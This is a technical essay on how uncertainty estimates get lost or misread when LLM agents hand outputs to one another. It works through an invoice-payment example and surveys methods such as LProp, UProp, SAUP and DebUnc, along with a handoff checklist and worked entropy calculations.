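*Lost in Communication*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, looks for lost uncertainty by measuring it on both sides of a handoff between two agents. A subagent answers, and an orchestrator, which coordinates the work, relays the reply. The study applied four standard uncertainty estimators to each agent, using three open-weight models and tasks that involved recalling facts, estimating magnitudes and using tools.

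The subagent's uncertainty correlated only weakly with the orchestrator's, even when the researchers held the relayed content fixed, so changes to the content can't be the whole explanation. They call the effect "vanishing uncertainty".

A likely reason is that these estimators measure local confidence. Once "50,000" is in the orchestrator's input, the orchestrator will give the figure high token probabilities and repeat it in all ten samples, whether the extractor gave it a probability of 0.99 or 0.51.

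A weak correlation means that a developer who records uncertainty only at the last module cannot assume that the figure includes uncertainty from earlier modules. It does not show that the orchestrator's answers got worse, or that the orchestrator would have acted differently if it had received the subagent's figure.

Xia and colleagues point out that governance cannot later restore a signal that was lost between two technical components. If the only record is "limit: 50,000, pay, 0.95", an auditor who studies the 23 wrong payments cannot tell that the extractor registered uncertainty about some of them.

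### When a score changes its meaning

Adding a confidence field to the interface prevents this kind of loss, but the receiver also has to interpret the number correctly. Xia and colleagues argue that the meaning of an uncertainty estimate often goes wrong before its value does, and they name three ways this happens. They base these on a reading of the literature, which doesn't estimate how often each one occurs.

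*Semantic drift* occurs when a transformation changes what a quantity means. Suppose the search for the payment clause returns three passages with cosine similarities of 0.41, 0.39 and 0.35. To put all searches on the same scale, the code divides each score by the highest, so the best passage reaches the reasoner with a score of 1.0. The original score indicated a weak match, but the best passage in every search gets 1.0 after rescaling, so the new score indicates only that no other passage scored higher.

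Words for confidence can also change meaning between modules. An extractor might report any probability above 0.75 as "high", while the reasoner's prompt defines "high" as "almost certain". The reasoner then treats a reading with a probability of 0.8 the same as one with 0.99.

*Object drift* occurs when a receiver takes uncertainty about one thing as uncertainty about another. Suppose the retriever gives the payment clause a score of 0.9, the system stores this number next to the decision "pay", and an auditor reads it as a 90 percent chance that the payment is right. Clauses with limits of 50,000 and 5,000 would probably get almost the same score for the query "payment limit", so the score is almost no evidence about which limit applies, and even less about whether the company should pay.

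A calibrated probability can drift in the same way. If the system attaches the extractor's 0.8 to the decision on the $20,000 invoice, the figure happens to be close to the correct 0.77. For the earlier $3,000 invoice, 0.8 is too low, since the correct figure is 0.95. A tester who tried only invoices of around $20,000 would not notice the mistake.

Combining scores can also hide which item each score describes. Suppose the extractor gives 0.8 for the limit and 0.99 each for the expiry date and the account number, but the interface allows only one confidence score per document. The average, 0.93, doesn't show that nearly all the doubt concerns the limit, so the receiver might recheck the account number, or recheck nothing because 0.93 seems high enough. Xia and colleagues describe this risk for structured data such as graphs, where an uncertainty value may be kept but lose its link to the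 element it describes.

*Role mismatch* occurs when someone uses a signal for a purpose it isn't good enough for. Suppose a verifier scores every correct payment decision 0.97 and every wrong one 0.91. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, and an employee who reviews the lowest scores first will see all the errors before any correct decisions. Then a developer lets the system make every payment that scores above 0.9. All the wrong payments go through, because they score 0.91. A test at that threshold would have shown the problem.

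Retrieval coverage, which measures how much of the question the retrieved passages address, can lead to a similar mistake. Xia and colleagues mention systems that continue whenever coverage is adequate, although coverage is better suited to deciding whether to search again. In the invoice system, low coverage is a good reason to search again, since the limit may be missing, but high coverage is a weak reason to pay, since the clause may be out of date.

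These failures can occur together. Suppose a developer has a system pay an invoice whenever the retrieval score exceeds 0.8. The developer has treated a similarity as a probability, applied it to the payment decision instead of the retrieved passage, and used a score meant for ranking to decide whether to act. Recalibrating the retriever would help only after someone decided which event the score should predict. Here, that event is the payment being correct, so the developer would have to fit the score to records of correct and incorrect payments.

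### What the receiver can re-estimate

Shi and colleagues agree that it is useful and often necessary for the receiver to re-estimate uncertainty for itself, but they give a short proof of the limits of doing so. If the receiver calculates its uncertainty g(y*) from the output y* alone, any two sender states that produced the same output must get the same value, so no choice of g can distinguish a near-tie in the sender from a firm decision.

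Such a receiver can still be right on average. Suppose 90 of every 100 contracts are clear scans, for which the extractor is right 99 percent of the time, and 10 are blurred, for which it is right 80 percent of the time. A receiver with access to the extractor's overall record can assign every limit a 0.97 probability of being correct and be calibrated. But it can't single out the blurred contracts, which account for 2 of the 2.9 misread limits expected per 100 contracts. A person with the extractor's own probabilities and time to reread ten contracts would pick the blurred ones and find 2 misread limits on average, compared with about 0.3 in ten contracts picked at random.

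The proof doesn't cover a receiver that has other evidence, such as the contract itself or the supplier's payment history. This evidence can expose an error that the sender's uncertainty didn't reflect at all, which no signal inherited from the sender could do. But the receiver may need the sender's probabilities to interpret the evidence correctly.

Suppose the reasoner finds that all of the supplier's earlier invoices were below $4,000, and that such a history is five times as likely under a limit of 5,000 as under a limit of 50,000. If the extractor had given 50,000 a probability of 0.99, the odds in favour of that limit fall from 99:1 to about 20:1. This is a probability of 0.95, so the company should pay the $20,000. If the extractor had given it 0.8, the odds fall from 4:1 to 4:5, a probability of 0.44, and the company should refuse. The right decision therefore depends on the extractor's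 probability, which the handoff dropped.

Language models also don't always use the evidence they have. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) tests this with five receiving models on five benchmarks, holding the receiver's evidence fixed and varying only the upstream message. In the worst case reported, messages overrode 32 percent of the answers that the receiver otherwise got right, though typical losses may be much smaller. In 94 percent of audited cases, the receiver switched to the wrong answer in the message, so the message did more than distract it. Detecting and removing wrong messages recovered part of the loss.

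Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, measured how far receivers return to their own evidence. In 32 cases from Taiwan's 2025 campaigns to recall elected officials, chains of three commercial models judged whether the official should be recalled, on a scale from −1 to +1. Every model received the same official evidence, but only the first also read ten social media comments, most of them in favour of recall. Each model passed its stance, its confidence and a reason to the next.

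The comments moved the first model's stance by 0.171 and the third model's by 0.078, so more than half of the shift disappeared along the chain. In 366 of 576 handoffs, the inherited stance differed from what the receiver concluded from the official evidence alone. The receiver changed the stance in 42 percent of these cases and, on average, moved it about a quarter of the way to its own conclusion. The question has no agreed right answer, so the study measures influence, not accuracy. Still, the pattern suggests that re-estimation only partly corrects a biased handoff.

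Only 4.9 percent of the first models' reasons repeated a claim from the comments, so reading the messages more closely would not have helped much. The other reasons repeated no claims but still accompanied a shift of 0.147. When Hsu and colleagues removed the reason and sent only the stance and confidence fields, the later models' average deviation from their own conclusions fell from 0.097 to 0.021. A number sent without a reason may have little effect on the receiving model, which limits the harm from a misleading number but also weakens a useful warning.

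More context makes re-estimation more accurate. In *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) trained estimators to predict whether the last of four agents had answered wrongly. One version used that agent's own uncertainty signals, task, role and text. Another also used an estimate of each sender's risk of error and the messages the agent had received, which show whether it followed, revised or rejected them. On mathematical and medical questions, the second version had a higher AUROC in 46 of 54 comparisons.

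The average gain ranged from 0.015 to 0.030 in simple chains, depending on model size, and from 0.036 to 0.123 in systems where every agent saw all earlier outputs. Unlike Shi and colleagues, Ganguly and colleagues used labels based on correct answers, so their result is about actual errors. The result comes from Qwen3 models with at most 4 billion parameters. The method also works only once the receiver has finished its answer, so it can flag a payment decision for review but cannot help the reasoner make it.

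A sender can make re-estimation easier by passing on its evidence. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), subagents send an orchestrator their state (including any uncertainty), a request and the supporting evidence. Removing any one of these lowered success on the GAIA2 benchmark, and removing the evidence lowered it most. According to the paper, this is because the orchestrator needs the tool results to judge how reliable a report is. Each result averages only two runs, but the explanation fits the invoice case, where an image of the payment clause would show the reasoner that one digit is blurred.

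### Checking one handoff

An engineer can inspect a single handoff, such as the one from extractor to reasoner, in the following order.

1. Write down everything the sender had before it committed, including rejected alternatives and their probabilities, and compare this with the exact message the receiver gets.
2. Look for two sender states that produce the same message but should lead to different actions. For the $20,000 invoice, 0.99 and 0.51 for a limit of 50,000 are such a pair. If there are none, the loss is harmless for this decision.
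3. For every score in the message, name the event it is the probability of. If there is no such event, as with a cosine similarity, the receiver must not use the score as a probability.
4. Trace any rescaling, rounding, averaging or conversion into words between the two modules, and check that the score still belongs to the same field or document afterwards.
5. Find out what the receiver does with the score. If it triggers a payment or skips a review, test it at that threshold, even if it already works well for ranking.
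6. List the evidence the receiver has that did not come from the sender. If it has none, give it access to the source or don't count on it to catch the sender's errors.
7. Change only the uncertainty signal, for instance from 0.99 to 0.51, and run the receiver again. If it never behaves differently, the signal has arrived without having any effect.

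## Choosing what to send along with an output

Suppose two extractors each read a limit of $50,000 with a confidence of 0.6. The first assigns the remaining 0.4 to a limit of $60,000, and the second assigns it to a limit of $5,000. The first extractor's uncertainty doesn't affect the decision on the $20,000 invoice because both of its limits allow the payment, so "pay" is right with probability 0.95. The second extractor's alternative limit would reverse the decision, so "pay" is right with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59.

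A reasoner that receives only "50,000, confidence 0.6" gets the same message in both cases. If it sends every reading below 0.7 to a person, the check is wasted in the first case. If it accepts every reading above 0.5, it pays wrongly 41 percent of the time in the second case.

For a $55,000 invoice, the reverse is true. Whether the company may pay now depends on which of the first extractor's limits is correct, while both of the second extractor's limits forbid payment. How much a doubt matters therefore depends on a decision that the extractor may have no information about when it reads the contract. If the sender is given the decision, it can still send a single number suited to it, such as the probability that the limit is at least $20,000, which is 1.0 for the first extractor and 0.6 for the second. Otherwise, it has to send more detail.

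### Six carriers compared

| Carrier | What the receiver can do with it | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | Rank outputs or apply a threshold | A few tokens | Omits the alternatives and often what the number refers to |
| Hedge in words | Learn the reason for the doubt | A sentence or more, which later steps may have to reread | Code cannot calculate with "probably", and a summary may drop it |
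| Weighted list of alternatives | Work out the confidence for any decision, and reweight the list when evidence arrives | A few tokens per entry, plus token probabilities or repeated sampling | The true value may not be on the list |
| Score tied to a field or graph edge | Recheck only the doubtful element | A data format that both modules share | A later step averages the scores or detaches them from their elements |
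| Interval or set of probabilities | See whether the decision holds across the whole range | A sound basis for the end points and a rule for acting on them | The receiver takes the midpoint |
| Hidden vector | Extract details that the text leaves out | Access to model internals and a trained receiver | Another model, or a person, cannot read it |

The weighted list solves the problem of the two extractors, but it becomes hard to manage when several fields are uncertain together. Separate lists for the limit and the expiry date don't show whether their errors occur together. A joint list shows this by giving a weight to each combination of readings, but three fields with two readings each need eight entries.

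Tying scores to a structure can preserve such dependencies. Xia and colleagues describe systems that translate a text containing probabilities into an executable program. A solver, rather than the language model, then carries the uncertainty through the calculations.

An interval shows how precise the sender's probability estimate is. An extractor with a record of only a handful of contracts from a new supplier, rather than thousands like this one, could report that 50,000 is right with a probability between 0.5 and 0.95. For the $20,000 invoice, the confidence in "pay" then lies between 0.50 and 0.91. If the company requires at least 0.7, the assistant should gather more evidence. If the extractor had reported only a single probability of 0.8, the confidence would be 0.77 and the assistant would pay. A credal set, which is a set of whole probability distributions, extends the same idea to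 several alternatives.

### Beliefs about a tool's arguments

A module that calls a tool has to choose a value for every argument. In the earlier example of the two companies named "Meyer Ltd", the model gave one a probability of 0.55 and sent that company's ID to the database. A weighted list of possible arguments lets the system decide whether to ask for clarification before making the call.

*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SAGE, a method that Suri and colleagues published in 2025. SAGE models uncertainty over the candidate tool calls and the possible values of their arguments. It then scores questions by the expected value of perfect information, which is how much the expected outcome would improve if someone revealed the right value before the call. The score determines whether the system asks a targeted question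 or executes the best call.

Suppose correcting a payment to the wrong Meyer Ltd costs $500, and asking an employee takes $10 of their time. Paying without asking has an expected loss of 0.45 × $500 = $225, so the assistant should ask. If the tool only looks up an address, and a wrong lookup costs $1, the expected loss is 45 cents and the assistant should go ahead. The expected loss is the most a question could be worth, because the employee's answer may be unclear or wrong.

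Other methods use different criteria for asking the user a question. *CLEAT* (2026) compares its method against threshold rules that score the ambiguity of the request, uncertainty about the user's intent, or the expected benefit of asking. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trains agents with rewards for questions that most reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. But asking whether the limit is $50,000 or $60,000 would reduce uncertainty without helping with the $20,000 invoice, which is below both limits.

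In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) learn from the consequences of actions instead of using explicit beliefs about arguments. They saved 1,036 decision points in ToolSandbox, a benchmark for multi-step tool use. They tried every permitted kind of action from a copy of each point: asking the user, searching, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. The same agent then finished the task without restrictions. They used the 3,115 outcomes to train a small controller that predicts each action's chance of success, its cost and the risk of an unauthorised irreversible step.

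Adding the controller raised the benchmark's overall score by up to 0.0575 for an agent based on Qwen3-4B. The controller also beat a decision rule adapted from SAGE by 0.1506, though this comparison did not test the complete SAGE system. Each action has only one recorded outcome, so chance may have decided some of the comparisons the controller learned from. Liu and colleagues use the controller's predictions to rank actions and do not assume the predictions are calibrated, so a developer who passed its predicted chance of success to another module as a probability would create a role mismatch.

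### Confidence in messages between agents

In a multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. A confident wrong answer can persuade the others. Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang (2024), in *DebUnc*, tested whether attaching confidence to the messages helps. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds and then took a majority vote. As Lin and colleagues point out, attaching confidence lets the receivers discount unreliable messages as they arrive instead of only at the vote.

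Yoffe and colleagues compared two ways of conveying confidence. The first writes a score from 1 to 10 into the receiver's prompt. The second changes the receiver's attention weights, which determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next one, so that the words of more confident agents have more influence. They calculated confidence from token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They also tested an "oracle" signal that was high exactly when an answer was right. Producing this signal requires knowing the correct answers, so it only shows how much a better signal could achieve.

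| How debaters received confidence | Mistral-7B, entropy | Mistral-7B, oracle | Llama-3-8B, entropy | Llama-3-8B, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Score in the prompt | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Attention to all agents' answers | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The figures are average accuracies over several benchmarks, with 100 questions from each and five runs. With the realistic signal, the gains are at most two points, close to the margin of error. They are small partly because the two realistic measures Yoffe and colleagues tried were weak, with average AUROCs of only 0.627 and 0.617.

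A second obstacle, visible in the oracle columns, is that the debaters made little use of the score in their prompt. Even when the score was always right, accuracy rose by only four points. This agrees with Hsu and colleagues' finding that a stance and confidence sent without a reason had little effect on the next model. When the same information acted on attention directly, accuracy rose by 14 points for Mistral-7B and nine for Llama-3-8B. But attention scaling requires access to the model's code, and an agent's influence also depends on where its answer appears in the prompt.

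The scores in the prompt are also only relative, because Yoffe and colleagues rescale them to average 5 across agents. Three agents that are equally sure each get a 5, and so do three that are equally unsure. The scores can therefore help a debater choose between other agents, but they cannot show that the whole group should ask a person.

Later work mostly keeps confidence in the text and tries to make the receiver use it. In *Hear Both Sides* (2026), each debater's prompt includes scores based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) prompts debaters to pay special attention to one another's scores and to examine low-confidence answers further. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) trains agents with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards. The agents learn to state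 calibrated scores from 0 to 10 and, separately, to use the scores they receive. Training them to use the scores addresses the weakness that the oracle exposed.

### How LProp passes on and updates a list

Shi, Zhang and colleagues, who earlier wrote the paper on confidence laundering, built a system around a hidden carrier. *LProp* (2026) combines the carrier with a weighted list, so that each alternative is sent with its own vector. The method has four steps.

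1. *Build the list.* The sending module, called the source, reads the question and some private evidence. For each candidate answer aᵢ it records a weight wᵢ and a vector hᵢ. For yes/no and multiple-choice questions, the candidates are the permitted answers. To get hᵢ, the software appends the answer to the source's prompt, reads the model's final hidden state and compresses it to 64 numbers.
2. *Hand over.* The receiver gets the list, the question and any later evidence, but not the source's private text.
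3. *Update.* A small trained network revises the weights each time new evidence arrives.
4. *Read out.* The system picks the candidate with the largest weight. Its uncertainty is one minus that weight.

The update first mixes the inherited weights bᵢ with the weights pᵢ that the new evidence supports, and then adjusts each candidate separately:

w̃ᵢ = (1 − α) bᵢ + α pᵢ

wᵢ ∝ w̃ᵢ · exp(ρᵢ)

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the new evidence counts in the mixture. The adjustment ρᵢ depends on the candidate's hidden vector and the evidence. The symbol ∝ means the system rescales the weights to add up to 1.

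For yes/no questions, α is 0 and only the adjustment remains, so the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. In the earlier example, the supplier's small past invoices were five times as likely under a limit of 5,000 as under 50,000. If ρ is ln 5 (about 1.61) higher for 5,000 than for 50,000, the weight of 50,000 falls from 0.8 to 0.44, as it did there. However, LProp learns ρ from labelled examples instead of deriving it from stated likelihoods.

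For tasks with more candidates, a trained gate sets α. If the new evidence gives 50,000 a weight of 0.3 and α is 0.5, the mixture gives it 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 before the adjustment. In some tasks, the update also revises the hidden vectors. It compares the network's output for the new evidence with its output for a reference, such as the question alone, so evidence identical to the reference changes nothing.

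Training on questions with known answers updates only the small networks and leaves the language model fixed. The loss adds a Brier penalty to −log w(y), which penalises a low weight on the correct entry y. The system then averages the probabilities from three separately trained networks.

#### Source, receiver and results

Shi and colleagues turned four question-answering benchmarks into handoffs from a source to a receiver. For BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about short passages, the source reads the first third of the passage and the receiver gets the other two thirds one at a time. For StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions require several facts, the first search result is private and later ones are public. For mathematics questions from MMLU, a private draft solution comes before a public derivation and a check of it. For HotpotQA, the source reads the best-matching half of the passages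 and the receiver gets the rest in two groups.

On one recorded mathematics question, the source gave a weight of 0.92 to answer D and 0.05 to the correct answer, B. The update raised B's weight to 0.77 after the public derivation and to 0.87 after the check. Shi and colleagues chose this case afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such recoveries happen.

The experiment used two language models and compared LProp with four existing methods for tracking uncertainty over several steps: SAUP, UProp, TRACER and AUQ. F1 measures how closely the answer's words match the reference, and equals accuracy on all the benchmarks except HotpotQA. The comparison figure in each cell is the best result among those four methods on that measure.

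| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B: F1, LProp / best other | Qwen3-8B: AUROC, LProp / best other | Mistral-7B: F1, LProp / best other | Mistral-7B: AUROC, LProp / best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.831 / 0.787 | 0.796 / 0.704 | 0.801 / 0.719 | 0.766 / 0.579 |
| StrategyQA | 0.725 / 0.675 | 0.687 / 0.601 | 0.650 / 0.592 | 0.616 / 0.534 |
| MMLU mathematics | 0.895 / 0.892 | 0.810 / 0.667 | 0.589 / 0.468 | 0.725 / 0.450 |
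| HotpotQA | 0.525 / 0.513 | 0.747 / 0.653 | 0.402 / 0.290 | 0.850 / 0.601 |

LProp scores highest in every cell, and its advantage is clearest in AUROC. With Qwen3-8B, its F1 gains on MMLU and HotpotQA are far smaller than the margins of error, which are roughly 0.035 to 0.04. Some of the largest AUROC gains are over methods that performed poorly. On MMLU with Mistral-7B, the other four methods all scored below 0.5, meaning they tended to assign higher confidence to wrong answers than to right ones.

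LProp also used the fewest tokens in all eight settings. On BoolQ with Qwen3-8B, it used 578 tokens per question, while the alternatives used between 1,633 and 4,733. On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, it used only 12 percent fewer tokens than the next-lowest method. These counts leave out training, storage and extracting hidden states.

#### How much the hidden vectors contribute

LProp's lead over the other methods combines the effect of the hidden vectors with that of task-specific training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the carrier. Shi and colleagues trained LProp on 4,096 labelled BoolQ questions and 512 questions for each of the other tasks. They trained the other methods only where the original method required it. For three methods that only estimate risk, they also allowed one final round of reflection on the answer.

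A second experiment, which used only Qwen3-8B, is more informative because it varies what the receiver gets while keeping the questions and evidence the same. The table shows the number of correct answers.

| What the receiver used | BoolQ (of 1,000) | StrategyQA (of 480) | MMLU mathematics (of 314) | HotpotQA (of 512) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source's first answer, unrevised | 709 | 313 | 281 | 245 |
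| Weights only | 781 | 320 | 282 | 242 |
| Weights only, simpler network of equal size | 819 | 334 | 276 | 247 |
| Text summary of the private evidence, 128 tokens | 825 | 352 | 285 | 254 |
| Weights and hidden vectors | 840 | 361 | 287 | 263 |

The receivers in the second, third and last rows could all learn from the same labelled questions. The hidden vectors added 5 to 27 right answers, or 1.6 to 5.6 percentage points, over the better of the two weights-only receivers, so they contribute something that the weights alone don't contain.

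The text summary came within two points on every benchmark. Shi and colleagues do not list it among the controls they retrained, each for its own kind of input, so retraining might narrow the gap. A developer who cannot access hidden states may therefore lose little accuracy by sending a short summary of the evidence instead, though every receiver has to use tokens to read it.

The list of candidates also limits what LProp can correct. On HotpotQA, where answers are open-ended, the source generates four answers and merges duplicates. Another entry, OTHER, holds the weight for all remaining answers, but the system can never choose it. If the right answer is missing from the list, later evidence can raise the system's uncertainty but cannot lead it to that answer. In this experiment, the full method corrected 21 of 267 wrong answers on HotpotQA, compared with 182 of 291 on BoolQ, where both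 possible answers are always on the list. In the invoice system, the assistant should go back to the contract when OTHER has a high weight.

### Why richer signals are harder to pass on

Xia and colleagues observe that the more expressive a signal is, the harder it is for another module to accept without loss. LProp is an extreme case because only networks trained on the same model's hidden states can use its vectors, and replacing that model may mean retraining those networks. In the experiments, the source and receiver were always the same model. Many companies could not use LProp because they combine models from several providers and reach them through interfaces that return only text.

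A sender can use its hidden states to compute a better estimate of its uncertainty and send only that number. Shi and colleagues also trained a separate component that turns hidden states into one estimate of the risk that an answer is wrong. On HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B, its AUROC was 0.808, against 0.753 for semantic entropy. It had the advantage of training on 512 labelled questions, which semantic entropy doesn't need. Any receiver can accept such a number, but the problem of the two extractors returns because the number doesn't identify any alternatives to the output.

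The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting language models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent is a standard for passing messages and tasks between agents. Neither defined a field for uncertainty in its mid-2025 version. A tool result in the Model Context Protocol could contain text, structured data and an error flag. Content could also have a priority between 0 and 1, but this indicated importance, so reading it as confidence would be object drift. An Agent2Agent task could have the status "input required", which let an agent request clarification but not express a degree of doubt. Both protocols allowed extra metadata, so developers could attach their own uncertainty record if both sides agreed on its meaning. The specifications keep changing, so engineers should check the version they are using.

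### A handoff record for the invoice

For the invoice system, a weighted list tied to the limit field contains enough information to correct the decision, and ordinary code can read it. The extractor could send the following record, whose estimation details are invented for illustration.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | Payment limit: $50,000 |
| Alternatives and weights | $50,000: 0.80; $5,000: 0.20; any other amount: 0.00 |
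| What the weights are about | Which amount the payment clause of this contract states. They do not cover whether the contract is still in force or whether the company should pay. |
| How the extractor estimated them | Shares among 50 sampled readings of the clause, corrected against 400 contracts with known limits |
| Evidence | Image of the clause, with its page number |
| May be used for | Calculating the probability that the limit covers a given invoice; choosing which field to recheck |
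| May not be used for | Approving a payment directly; rating the contract as a whole |

The reasoner can calculate 0.77 for the $20,000 invoice and 0.95 for the $3,000 one from this record, but the orchestration code should do the arithmetic because a language model may ignore the weights it is given, as the debaters in DebUnc largely did. The code can also enforce the last entry by rejecting any payment whose only support is the extractor's 0.80.

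The zero weight on other amounts needs the most care. It fits the example, where the extractor has only two readings, but a real extractor will sometimes miss the true limit altogether. Its developer can estimate the weight by counting how often the correct limit was missing from the list for the labelled contracts.

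## How to combine inherited and local uncertainty along a run

The orchestration code can use the extractor's record to calculate a confidence of 0.77 for the $20,000 invoice because it has only two limits to consider. An agent that searches, reads files and calls tools for twenty steps has far more possible histories than any code can list. Researchers have proposed ways to use the signals available at each step to estimate how much uncertainty a run has accumulated. Most of these methods produce a score that ranks runs by risk but is not a probability of success.

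### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Let D be the correct decision on the invoice, pay or refuse, and let X be the true payment limit. Information theory splits the uncertainty about D into two parts:

H(D) = H(D | X) + I(D; X)

H(D) is the entropy of the decision. H(D | X), the conditional entropy, is what would remain on average if someone revealed the limit. I(D; X), the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing the limit would reduce the uncertainty, so it is the part that the reasoner inherits from the extractor. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability p, the entropy in bits is

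h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

On the invoice, the calculation has three steps.

1. *Total uncertainty.* "Pay" is right with probability 0.77, so H(D) = h(0.77) = 0.77 × 0.377 + 0.23 × 2.120 = 0.78 bits.
2. *Local uncertainty.* If the limit is 50,000, "pay" is right with probability 0.95, and h(0.95) = 0.29. If the limit is 5,000, the probability is 0.05, and h(0.05) is also 0.29. Whatever the weights, the average is H(D | X) = 0.29 bits.
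3. *Inherited uncertainty.* The difference is I(D; X) = 0.78 − 0.29 = 0.49 bits.

The reasoner's own entropy therefore shows little more than a third of the total.

Adding the two modules' entropies also gives the wrong total. The extractor's split of 0.8 and 0.2 has an entropy of 0.72 bits, and 0.72 + 0.29 = 1.01 bits, which exceeds the one-bit maximum for a choice between two decisions. That sum measures the uncertainty about the limit and the decision together. Uncertainty about the limit adds to uncertainty about the decision only to the extent that the limit affects whether to pay. For the $3,000 invoice, which both limits allow, the extractor's entropy is still 0.72 bits, but the mutual information is zero and the total is 0.29 bits.

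### When a tool is unsure too

Many agents rely on tools that make mistakes, such as classifiers or search engines. In their survey of uncertainty as a control signal, Zhang and colleagues observe that most methods help an agent decide whether to call a tool but not how to handle errors in what it returns. In *Tools in the Loop*, Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025) address this gap for question answering with a framework that jointly considers the predictive uncertainty of the language model and the tool. They also apply it to retrieval-augmented generation. They report that the framework works especially well where the model's own knowledge is insufficient, though their experiment is a proof of concept.

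Suppose the reasoner also uses a tool to check whether the supplier contract is still in force, and the tool's "yes" is right with probability 0.9, independently of the extractor's errors. If the contract has lapsed, assume "pay" is right with probability 0.05, whatever the limit. The system-level confidence then falls to 0.9 × 0.77 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.70, and the total uncertainty, measured as entropy, rises to 0.88 bits.

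If someone confirmed whether the contract was in force, the uncertainty would fall to an average of 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.29 = 0.73 bits, so the tool contributes 0.15 bits. Revealing the limit as well would leave only the reasoner's 0.29 bits, so the limit contributes 0.44 bits.

These shares depend on the order of the calculation. If it starts with the limit, the limit contributes about 0.36 bits and the tool about 0.24. The total stays the same, but neither set of shares is a fixed measure of which module is to blame.

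### UProp: sampling the alternatives at every step

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, extend the identity to runs of any length. For the decision yₜ at step t, they write

H(yₜ) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + Σᵢ I(yₜ; yᵢ | yᵢ₊₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all earlier steps i. They call the first term intrinsic uncertainty and the sum extrinsic uncertainty. A developer can estimate the intrinsic term by asking the model for several decisions from the same history. The extrinsic term is much harder, because it requires the distribution of yₜ averaged over every history the agent might have had, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

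UProp approximates both terms as follows.

1. Sample N possible decisions for the first step.
2. Choose one at random, execute it, and sample N decisions for the next step given the result. Continue until the agent finishes.
3. Estimate each step's intrinsic uncertainty from the log-probabilities of its samples.
4. Estimate its extrinsic uncertainty from how much the samples at earlier steps differed from the decisions the agent executed.
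5. Add up both kinds over the run and normalise for its length.
6. Repeat for Z runs and average. To score one particular answer, use only the runs that end in it.

By default, N and Z are both 10.

The approximation in step 4 is the weak point. For one chosen history, the exact quantity is the distance between the distribution of the current decision after that history and its average over all histories. On the $20,000 invoice, it is 0.18 bits after a reading of 50,000 and 1.75 bits after a reading of 5,000. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, these average to 0.49. UProp can't compute the average over all histories, so it replaces it with the distribution after the chosen history, multiplied by a factor that depends on how similar the other samples were to the chosen one. When the formula divides one distribution by the other, the current decision cancels out. What remains is

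−log Σₙ K(dₙ),

where dₙ is the distance between the nth sample at the earlier step and the chosen one, and K is a function that shrinks as the distance grows.

The estimate therefore depends on how much the earlier samples differ, not on whether the difference would change the next decision, so it is the same for the $3,000 invoice as for the $20,000 one. Duan and colleagues measure distance by fuzzy string matching, which compares characters. By a standard measure of this kind, "50,000" and "5,000" are 91 percent alike, while "50,000" and "60,000" are 83 percent alike. Confusing 50,000 with 60,000, which is harmless, would thus register as more inherited uncertainty than confusing 50,000 with 5,000, which leads to wrong payments.

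The normalisation causes another problem. Duan and colleagues want to prevent long runs from scoring high merely because they have many steps, so they divide the total by a sum that itself contains the extrinsic uncertainty. With uₜ for a step's intrinsic and eₜ for its extrinsic uncertainty, a run's score is

Σₜ (uₜ + eₜ) / Σₜ (1 + eₜ/uₜ).

Even with exact values, this can give the riskier of two decisions the lower score. The $3,000 invoice scores (0.72 + 0.29) / 2 = 0.50, while the $20,000 invoice, where the second step also inherits 0.49 bits, scores 1.50 / 3.72 = 0.40.

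The case for using UProp in practice therefore has to rest on its measured performance. Duan and colleagues tested five language models on 144 tasks in a Linux operating system and on 200 questions from StrategyQA. On the Linux tasks, UProp's average AUROC was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for averaging the steps' entropies over the same samples. On StrategyQA, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Because both methods used the same samples, these small gains come from the formula and not from extra computation. With 144 tasks, a difference of one or two points for a single model could easily be due to chance. In an ablation, dropping the extrinsic term lowered AUROC by 4.4 to 6.7 points on the Linux tasks, so variation at earlier steps seems to help predict failure, even when measured this crudely.

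### SAUP: giving pivotal steps more weight

A simple average weights every step equally, although misreading a payment limit usually matters more than writing a clumsy search query. In *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) propose SAUP (situation awareness uncertainty propagation), which estimates each step's uncertainty with any existing single-step measure, weights it according to the step's situation, and combines the weighted values into one score for the run. According to Shi and colleagues, the weights reflect how far the agent's reasoning has drifted and how well it fits the observations.

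In its simplest form, a weighted score is

S = Σₜ wₜuₜ / Σₜ wₜ,

where uₜ is the uncertainty of step t and wₜ its weight. Suppose a run has ten steps, and the extractor's reading of the limit has an uncertainty of 0.72 while each of the nine others has 0.1. The plain average is 0.16. If the reading gets a weight of 3 and the others get 1, the score rises to 0.26.

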